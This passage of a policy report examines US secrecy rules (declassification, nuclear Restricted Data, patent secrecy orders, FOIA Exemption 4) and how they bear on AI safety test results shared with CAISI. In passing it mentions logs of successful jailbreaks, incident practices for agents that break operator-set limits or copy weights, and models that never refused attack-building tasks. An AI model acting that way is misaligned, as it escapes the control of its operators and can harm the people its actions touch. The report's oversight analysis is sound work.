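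About 1,200 appeals were still waiting. At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to decide them all. It also closed 44 appeals for administrative reasons and received 34 new ones, so the backlog shrank by 24. At that rate, clearing it would take about 50 years. One of the decided cases, whose number suggests it dated from 2014, concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. The panel released those documents in full after more than six decades of secrecy.

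ISOO announced changes to the panel's procedures in August 2026. More than half of the waiting appeals were there because an agency had missed a deadline, so the panel will vote on whether to send such cases back for a decision. Its staff will also look for cases that could settle many others, and will check that agencies have put the panel's rulings into their classification guides. Settling many cases at once could greatly reduce the backlog. Sending back the missed-deadline cases will shorten the panel's list, but it returns requesters to the agencies that failed to answer them, so its value depends on whether ISOO can get those agencies to act.

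Even a quick appeal would not help someone who argues that the public needs to know. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* (2016) that FOIA, review on request and internal challenges all leave properly classified information secret. The order lets the head of an agency decide, in exceptional cases, that the public interest outweighs secrecy, but it provides no formal way to raise the question. If a classified test uncovered a flaw that other AI developers could fix, their need to know about it would not by itself win an appeal.

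### Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act

Restricted Data is the legal category for information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material that fuels them, and using that material to generate energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category and made such information secret automatically, and the 1954 Act that replaced it kept the category. Lawyers call the information "born secret", and it falls into the category even if the government does not own or control it.

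The category can therefore cover private research. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. Under the executive order, the department could have done this only if the government had some claim to the information.

Restricted Data has no expiry date either, and the 25-year rule does not apply to it. It stays secret until the Energy Department decides that publication would not pose an undue risk to defence and security. The Pentagon takes part in decisions about the military use of weapons, and Britain in decisions about data it shares. Agencies must also look for stray nuclear data in other old files, which slows the release of records that have little to do with weapons.

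The case for such a strict rule is that a workable bomb design is dangerous whoever wrote it, and remains so for decades. The main objection is that the rule can make a private citizen's own reasoning a state secret. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had worked from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

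Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI. A company's tests might reveal something as dangerous as a weapon design, but to classify the findings, the government still needs one of the links that the executive order requires, unless they fall within the nuclear category.

### How a patent application becomes secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies even to private inventors with no connection to the government. A patent normally gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for publishing the invention. The Act lets the government block both the publication and the patent.

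1. **Screening.** The Patent Office checks every new application for subjects that might affect national security, including the provisional applications that inventors use to secure an early date, as Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes. It shows the ones it selects to defence agencies. The government has not released its current criteria, so inventors cannot reliably predict what it will select.
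2. **The order.** If the head of an interested agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents has to issue a secrecy order. For an invention that the government partly or wholly owns, the law sets a lower bar: that disclosure *might* cause harm. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce.
3. **The restrictions.** An order can do no more than control exports, or it can forbid nearly all disclosure. An inventor who deliberately breaks one risks losing the invention, a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. The applicant must meanwhile continue to answer the patent examiner, although the office will not grant the patent while the order lasts.
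4. **Renewal.** An order lasts for up to a year. The Patent Office renews it if the agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the law places no limit on the number of renewals.
5. **Compensation.** Once an examiner finds that the invention would otherwise deserve a patent, the owner can claim for losses the order caused and for any government use of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. The owner has to prove the loss, which is hard for an invention that has never been on sale.
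6. **Rescission.** The Patent Office lifts the order when the agency that asked for it says that disclosure is no longer harmful. The office can then grant the patent and publish it.

This procedure does not cover an inventor who keeps an idea as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. That limits its relevance to AI companies, which can profit from a model without publishing how they built it.

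Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* compiles the Patent Office's annual counts of secrecy orders. The last column of the table below gives the orders rescinded each year as a share of those in force when the year began.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | New, on private inventors | Rescinded | Share rescinded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 0.14% |
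| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 0.65% |

At the 2024 pace of 40 a year, rescinding all the orders in force when that year began would take more than 150 years. The pace was faster in fiscal 2018, when the Federation of American Scientists reported 77 rescissions, about 1.3 per cent of the orders in force. Legally, each annual renewal is a review, but these rates suggest that agencies seldom conclude that an invention has become safe to publish. Some of the technology may still be sensitive, but outsiders cannot check because they cannot read the applications.

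Figures for fiscal 2025 come only from weaker sources. An anonymous web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), evidently updated since its stated date, lists 6,543 secrecy orders in force, with 102 new orders and 30 rescinded during the year. A video transcript, *Your patent sucks*, gives the same total and reports 18 new orders on private inventors. These figures are consistent with the 2024 total and would mean that 0.46 per cent of orders were rescinded.

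Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new secrecy orders between 2020 and 2024, or 11 per cent. Most orders concern inventions developed with government support, so the number in force greatly overstates how often the government stops outside inventors from disclosing their work. The armed forces and other defence agencies caused the jump in 2024, and the Navy alone sponsored 168 new orders.

The end of a war has released far more inventions from secrecy than annual review has. After 1945 the Patent Office rescinded 6,575 wartime secrecy orders. The 1951 Act made the power to issue such orders permanent in peacetime, when no comparable event prompts a general release.

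### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

Two secrecy orders in 1978 helped bring about a different arrangement for research on codes. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other covered a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in Seattle. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, prompted both orders. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months.

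University research on cryptography was growing quickly, and most of it never passed through the Patent Office. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, worried that published papers would help foreign governments strengthen their codes or attack American ones. At his urging, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group of academics and an NSA lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Davida, a member, dissented, arguing that restraints on research would damage the field and that the NSA had not shown a need for them.

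Under the scheme, researchers could send the NSA a manuscript before publishing it. The agency would read it promptly, and if it saw a danger, it could ask the author to change or withhold the paper, giving its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to an advisory committee. Neither the agency's request nor the committee's advice was binding, so the author could still publish.

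Like Breit's wartime committee, the NSA's review relied on consent, but its reviewers were officials of an agency with its own interest in the outcome. Breit's committee could also count on the editors of a few journals to hold papers back, whereas the NSA had only the author's cooperation. Authors risked little by taking part, because the agency objected to few of the papers they sent.

Whether an NSA objection stopped publication could depend on whom the agency asked to cooperate. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described new encryption methods. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, complied. But a reviewer had given a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who campaigned against restrictions on cryptography. Gilmore, who had made no promise to the NSA, posted the unclassified paper to an internet discussion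 group.

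## Nuclear plant safety reports given in confidence to the regulator

The operators of American nuclear plants, like the researchers who sent their papers to the NSA, shared documents with a federal agency voluntarily. The researchers could still publish their papers, but the operators wanted their documents kept from the public permanently. A campaign group sued for the documents and lost in 1992. The ruling still affects what happens to safety data that a company gives the United States government.

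### What the plant operators shared

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough, and that the industry should set and police its own higher standards. Plant operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how INPO worked. It evaluated each plant about every 17 months, studied breakdowns, and sent warnings, known as SEE-IN reports, to other plants that might have the same problem. It had no legal power over its members and relied on peer pressure.

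The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, could see these documents on condition that it did not make them public without INPO's consent. This condition, a form of originator control, had no end date. INPO also sent its evaluations to an insurer that the operators sponsored, but not to the operators' liability insurers.

The agreement was not legally binding, and NRC staff told GAO that they would release any INPO report in their possession if FOIA required it. However, the NRC had instructed its inspectors that they could read the plant evaluations but not take possession of them, copy them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. This instruction probably protected the evaluations better than the agreement did, because FOIA applies to an agency's records, and a document that never enters the agency's files is very hard to obtain.

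The secrecy kept some safety information from the public. The NRC publishes its own notices about safety problems that could affect several plants, and at the time it issued about 90 a year. Over two years it dropped about 12 planned notices, roughly one in sixteen of those it would otherwise have issued, because INPO had already warned the plants. One concerned relief valves that workers had set wrongly at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. The operators learned of the problem from INPO, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought it might be widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had already warned the plants. The public could still see reports of individual events, which operators had to send directly to the NRC.

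### The lawsuit and the 1992 ruling

The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the campaign group Public Citizen, sued the NRC under FOIA for the SEE-IN reports. The NRC relied on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is confidential or privileged and that the agency got from a "person", a term that includes companies. The trial court ruled for the NRC in 1986 and, after a first appeal, again in 1990.

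In that first appeal, in 1987, the court accepted that the safety reports were commercial because publishing them could materially affect the fortunes of the companies that owned the plants, even though INPO was a non-profit. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion.

The harder question was whether the reports were confidential. Since 1974, courts had followed *National Parks*, which treated information as confidential if its release would either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), the judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed to reconsider the matter together.

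The judges decided the case in August 1992 by seven votes to four, with opinions by Buckley, Randolph and Ginsburg. Buckley's majority opinion kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies must supply. For information supplied voluntarily, it created a much easier test, under which the government can withhold commercial information without anyone having to show that release would do harm, as long as the supplier would not customarily release it to the public.

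*The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (Department of Justice, 1993) explains that the reasoning depended on what the government stands to lose. If an agency publishes information that a company volunteered, the company may "refuse further cooperation" and give the agency nothing next time. A company that is legally required to report cannot refuse, so the agency's main worry is that the company's reports will become less reliable.

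The NRC could have compelled INPO to hand over the reports by regulation or subpoena. The campaigners argued that agencies and industries could therefore keep information from the public by agreeing that companies would volunteer it. The majority answered that an unused power does not make a submission compulsory, and that the NRC could decide for itself how best to get the information it needed. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because it lets an agency choose the easier secrecy test by not using its powers. The agency may want secrecy too, since the reports can show how well it is regulating.

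Ginsburg wrote the dissent. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the four dissenters objected that the new rule departed from precedent, conflicted with FOIA's main purpose of disclosure and ignored the character of the information requested. The last objection matters most for safety data, because the majority's rule gives a warning about a reactor's valves the same protection as a price list.

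The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993. Anyone making a FOIA request can sue in Washington, and a company trying to stop a release generally can too. The ruling therefore mattered to agencies across the country, as the Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993) pointed out.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

A dispute about food stamps ended the stricter test for compelled information. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the programme. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. A grocers' trade group appealed when the department did not.

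The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the grocers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that "confidential" has its ordinary meaning, private or secret, and that the statute does not require proof of substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court also saw no good reason to give the same word two very different meanings depending on how the information reached the agency.

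This gave information that companies were required to submit much the same protection as information they volunteered. The change was large, because the Justice Department had told agencies in 1993 that most of the commercial information they held was required.

The Court did not decide whether the government's assurance is essential. In its October 2019 guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Department of Justice advises agencies to consider it anyway. An assurance can be implied, for example by a long history of keeping similar records private. Courts have been firmer that information generally loses its protection if an agency tells companies it will publish what they send.

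### The duty to foresee harm

In 2016 Congress amended FOIA so that an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The newspaper had filed its request before then, so the Supreme Court did not apply this rule.

Courts disagree about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. A federal judge in California held in 2019 that the loss of privacy when information is released is itself the harm. On that view, the requirement to show harm adds almost nothing. Judges in Washington have asked for more, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. An agency there must explain how release would, for instance, do "genuine harm" to the company's economic or business interests and so discourage others from submitting similar information. The phrase comes from Justice Stephen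 Breyer's partial dissent in *Argus Leader*, which Justice Ginsburg joined. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York also treated commercial or financial harm to the company as the relevant harm.

The Washington approach brings back some of what *Argus Leader* removed, though "genuine" harm is a lower bar than "substantial" competitive harm.

### An invented AI test report

Suppose an AI developer tests its own model and sends CAISI a report. The report contains the model's score on a test of hacking skill, a working method for getting past a safeguard, and an admission that managers ignored an earlier warning. The developer has kept all of it private, and CAISI has promised to do the same. A journalist then requests the report under FOIA.

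The score and the method are probably commercial, since they concern a product on sale and a rival could use them. The admission is less clearly commercial. A Washington court held in 2013 that damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. In 2023 the appeals court there added that information must be commercial in itself, not merely have commercial consequences if released. A judge in New York had already refused to treat details of Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the government had not shown that they were closely connected with business data such as sales figures. If the page about the managers contains nothing about the product, CAISI might have to release it while keeping the rest secret.

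If the developer sent the report voluntarily, the 1992 test would let CAISI withhold the commercial parts without showing harm. CAISI now has to foresee harm as well, but it has good arguments that a rival could exploit the findings and that other developers could stop sending reports once they saw this one in a newspaper. The journalist would probably not get the score or the method.

Suppose a federal law had required the report. Before 2019, CAISI could have withheld the score only by showing that release would cause substantial competitive harm or make future reports less reliable, so it might well have had to release it. Today a required report meets the definition of "confidential" as easily as a voluntary one. But CAISI can't argue that developers will stop reporting, because the law requires them to report. It could still argue that they would report less frankly, or that release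 would cause specific harm to the developer's business. The requirement therefore improves the journalist's chances somewhat but doesn't guarantee release. A law that specified in advance which parts the agency would publish would help far more.

A report counts as required only if the agency uses its authority to demand it. If CAISI had the power to demand reports but only asked for them, they would count as voluntary. If an agency made the report a condition of a government contract, it would count as required under the Justice Department's 1993 guidance, even though companies choose whether to bid.

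The rules are different for tests that the government runs itself, because the results may not be "obtained from a person". In 1969 a court found that Exemption 4 did not cover data from government tests of hearing aids, because manufacturers had supplied only the hearing aids. CAISI's own results from testing a developer's model look similar, but its report might also repeat technical details that the developer supplied, and in 2004 another court protected government inspectors' observations of a company's raisins. Other exemptions could also apply, including the one for classified information.

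Neither version of the report has a release date. Exemption 4 can last as long as the company keeps the information private, even after the faulty safeguard is fixed. The journalist could ask again after the fix, when the claim of harm would be weaker. CAISI would then normally consult the developer before releasing anything, and the developer could sue to prevent the release.

### The aviation rule

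A statute lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withhold safety data that people submit voluntarily, so the agency does not have to depend on Exemption 4. Under a federal rule, 14 CFR Part 193, the FAA must find that disclosure would discourage people from supplying that type of information, that receiving it helps the agency's safety work, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety duties. The FAA normally designates a whole reporting programme as protected after giving the public a chance to comment.

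Part 193 also lists occasions when the FAA discloses protected information:

- to explain a change in policy or regulation, using summaries that identify nobody;
- to correct a dangerous condition that continues uncorrected;
- to support a criminal investigation or prosecution;
- to comply with the law on threats to civil aviation.

Under Part 193, an airline that reports a fault and repairs it can expect confidentiality, but one that leaves the fault unrepaired may lose it. The INPO agreement had no similar condition. The condition gives the airline a reason to make the repair, and it makes release depend partly on whether the danger remains. However, Part 193 sets no date for releasing the files, and a passenger reading an anonymous summary cannot tell which airline had the problem.

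### Whether confidentiality improved safety

INPO's officials told GAO that publication would make plant staff less candid and operators more defensive, and that operators would aim only for the legal minimum to avoid public criticism. The officials knew the plants well, so these predictions are plausible, but they are not measurements, and INPO had an obvious interest in making them. When GAO asked NRC staff about this, they pointed GAO to INPO's statement and to the 1990 court ruling, which found that breaking the promise of confidence would make the NRC less effective.

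The operators also had reasons to cooperate that did not depend on secrecy. They faced pressure from their peers, and their insurer read the evaluations. Some might have kept taking part even if INPO had published shortened evaluations, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Aviation provides better evidence about the volume of reporting. NASA runs a confidential system that has collected well over a million reports since 1976, mostly from pilots. People clearly will report when they trust the recipient, but the system also offers many of them protection from FAA penalties, so the total does not measure the effect of confidentiality alone. NASA removes identifying details and publishes a large selection of the reports, which suggests that people can be candid about a mistake as long as their names are not published.

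A report without plant names does not help someone who lives near a badly run reactor and wants to know which plant it is. The regulator is supposed to act on that person's behalf. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had cut one type of inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. NRC staff said their inspectors already knew about any significant problem that INPO found.

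Public Citizen later disputed that. According to *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*, an article in the trade newspaper *Energy Daily*, the group compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated. Public Citizen was a long-standing critic of the industry, and an issue missing from an NRC assessment may have been minor or already fixed. People living near the plants could not check whether this was so, because INPO's reports were still confidential.

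## The testing agreements between American developers and CAISI

Like the nuclear plant operators, American AI developers voluntarily share safety data with a federal agency. Five have testing agreements with CAISI. The public knows the terms mainly from a short government announcement in May 2026, which the Commerce Department removed from its website within a week. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI has since published at least two, both about Chinese models.

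### From two developers to five

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Biden administration had set up the institute in November 2023. The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed the institute's purpose. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instructed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

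On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but Meta was not among the five developers with agreements.

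NIST did not explain what the renegotiation changed. One difference may be the use of classified settings, since Lutnick's 2025 instructions mentioned unclassified evaluations and the 2026 agreements support classified ones. Testing in a classified setting could keep the results secret for decades.

CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and nobody has to act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives an example from 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

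### The terms that are public

CAISI can test a model before and after its developer releases it. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. It has published reports on only a few models.

NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what testing with reduced safeguards meant in one case. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with three American models: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To measure the American models' capabilities, CAISI used versions without system-level safeguards, which are the filters and other controls that a company runs around a model. These versions kept their model-level safeguards, which are the refusals that a company trains into the model itself. CAISI tested how well safeguards work separately, using the versions available to the public. A model with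 "reduced safeguards" can therefore still refuse some requests, and its score may understate what someone who stole the model could get out of it after removing the refusals too.

Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests. They also give regular feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from across government that CAISI convenes. CAISI needs this help because a small office can't employ specialists in every kind of weapon. Transformer reports that CAISI has about $15 million in funding for 2026, a third of it from a loan, and that its British counterpart, UK AISI, has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Bringing in experts from other agencies also means that more people see the developers' data.

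### The terms that are not public

None of the public descriptions of the agreements covers these points:

- how long CAISI may keep a model version, a developer's documents or the logs of its tests, and whether it ever has to delete them;
- whether an evaluator from another agency may take results back to that agency, and whether the developer has to consent before CAISI passes anything on;
- whether a developer can review or block a CAISI report about its model;
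- any date or event after which CAISI or the developer must publish the results.

The agreements may well have unpublished terms that cover some of this. But as far as outsiders can tell, CAISI could find a serious flaw, the developer could fix it, and neither would ever have to publish the finding.

Keeping test logs is a security problem as well as a legal one. Logs of successful attacks on a model amount to a collection of jailbreaks, so an agency that keeps every log from 40 evaluations holds material worth stealing. But deleting every log would leave testers without the old results they need to tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

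NIST's only comment on how the agreements are drafted is that they have the flexibility to respond rapidly to advances in AI. That flexibility helps testers when a model arrives at short notice, but one can't tell from the comment what happens to the data afterwards.

### How CAISI protects the data

The GLM-5.2 report contains the most concrete public evidence of how CAISI accesses the models it tests. CAISI queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud-based services. It downloaded the Chinese models, whose weights are public, and ran them on its own cloud servers. The American companies therefore do not seem to have given CAISI their weights for these tests, which avoids the most serious theft risk, that someone steals the weights from CAISI. But CAISI sent its test questions to services it did not run, and a company that logged them could learn what was in the test.

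To get around this problem, CAISI began working in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on methods of evaluating AI systems that keep data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Good methods could let developers keep their models private and testers keep their questions private.

On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices are aimed at organisations working with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, and particularly with unreleased agents whose safeguards are reduced. By the time they were published, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told agencies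 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the advice. Organisations should give each agent access only to what its task requires, let it connect only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway, and watch for any way it could copy model weights. After an incident, they should preserve the weights and the test environment for as long as investigators need them.

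Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies' document draws on CAISI's own experience of running secure tests. The document is probably a fair guide to how CAISI works, but it advises others and does not commit CAISI to anything.

### What developers promise to tell the government

A developer's own safety framework may add little to these agreements. One framework, which says only that the developer "aims" to inform the authorities, applies only to models that have reached a critical capability level. CAISI may see a model long before that point, so the agreement matters more than the framework for an ordinary pre-release test.

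The October practices go further by calling on developers to voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA when an agent, without being instructed to, does something significant that breaks the limits its operator set. Developers should report near misses too. The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The practices therefore pair reporting with publication, which the public terms of the testing agreements don't do. But the developer decides what is appropriate and faces no consequences for staying silent.

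### What CAISI published before June 2026

The institute's early reports covered American models. In late 2024, it published joint reports with the British institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Later reports focused on Chinese models with public weights, which CAISI could test without anyone's agreement. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned about censorship in the models' answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time.

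NIST published its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) on 1 May. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier on tests of hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to a summary in Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

### The order to stop publishing

The announcement of the three new agreements was gone from the Commerce Department's site by the afternoon of Monday 11 May, six days after it went up. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that visitors got an error message instead. The link later led to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions about the removal, and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* found no public statement from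 the companies. The removal hid little because MeriTalk and others had already published the main terms.

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order. The report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter. President Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It sets up a classified process for measuring the hacking skills of AI models. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing models internally.

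All of this comes from unnamed sources. The White House's statement to the Journal praised Cairncross's work in general terms. No written instruction is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the instruction covered every assessment or who was supposed to decide when it ended.

### Whether publication has resumed

CAISI was publishing model assessments again by late July. It completed its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, but the text includes a stock market figure from 17 July, so the final version cannot have come out before then. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, developed GLM-5.2 and signed the Seoul commitments. The table gives some of the report's scores, in per cent.

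| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

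GLM-5.2 roughly matched the American models on science questions but was far behind on hacking. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, and it never refused.

CAISI's report about a Chinese model includes capability scores for three American models without their system-level safeguards. CAISI released the scores some weeks after officials had reportedly stopped its assessments, and it has not explained why they could appear in the report.

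CAISI and UK AISI jointly wrote NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the weights were due to become public. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 (the earlier report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4). It failed in all 41 tasks to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The most capable models succeeded in 20 tasks on average.

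The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders, which makes it easier to attack than most real ones.

These reports leave out propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which CAISI used to cover. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but has no section on censorship. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick, citing reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship even though the AI Action Plan told it to publish such evaluations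 "as appropriate" (Khanna, 2026). He also asked the department to justify blocking CAISI's reports and removing the May announcement, and requested an answer by 1 September.

The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but that claim is too sweeping. Besides the July assessments and the October practices, CAISI helped produce a chemistry test called DualChem, which its partner Scale AI released on 28 October. On 24 November, CAISI released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The claim may still be right about assessments of particular models since August, when CAISI last updated the Kimi K3 report.

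Scale published results from the DualChem benchmark but withheld the test data to keep the test usable. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 models on it. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

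### The arguments over the halt

Officials have not published their reasons for the halt, so outsiders can only infer them. Mythos and similar models can carry out cyberattacks, and a thief could use a government ranking to choose which one to steal. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who opposed the halt, accepted that adversaries might steal American technology. Another possible reason is that the new order gave several agencies a classified way of measuring hacking skill, and readers might have worked out part of that method if CAISI had kept publishing scores from similar tests.

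Budd objected in a letter, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products (reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", a phrase that allows for delaying or cutting dangerous passages.

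OpenAI argued for a stronger CAISI with more resources, though a developer may have its own reasons to prefer a familiar civilian tester to an intelligence agency. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, found that both technology companies and policy groups worried about how little the government was disclosing. This is some evidence against the idea that CAISI had to disclose so little to keep developers cooperating.

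Publication also lets people check the tester's work. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or the companies may have left its findings out. A CAISI report on those models could show which happened.

The need for such a check has grown since June. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Being able to compare the centre's reports from before and after the change would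 help readers judge which is happening.

A short pause to decide which hacking results were too dangerous to publish was defensible, but a halt to all assessments is much harder to defend, because the July reports gave scores and described weak safeguards without including a working attack. The pause was supposed to last while the government implemented the executive order, but nobody has announced who decides when that work is finished.

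## The secret 2026 framework for government access before release

Executive Order 14409, which reportedly led officials to halt CAISI's publications in June 2026, also required agencies to design a framework for giving the government early access to the most capable AI models. The agencies finished it around 1 August and discussed it with AI companies but have not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text, and on 30 October the government replied that every record it had found was exempt from release. The dispute is mainly about the government's own rules rather than the companies' data.

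### What section 3 of the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is public. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, the cybersecurity agency) 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department.

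Clause (a) requires a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Only cyber capabilities matter under this clause, so the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

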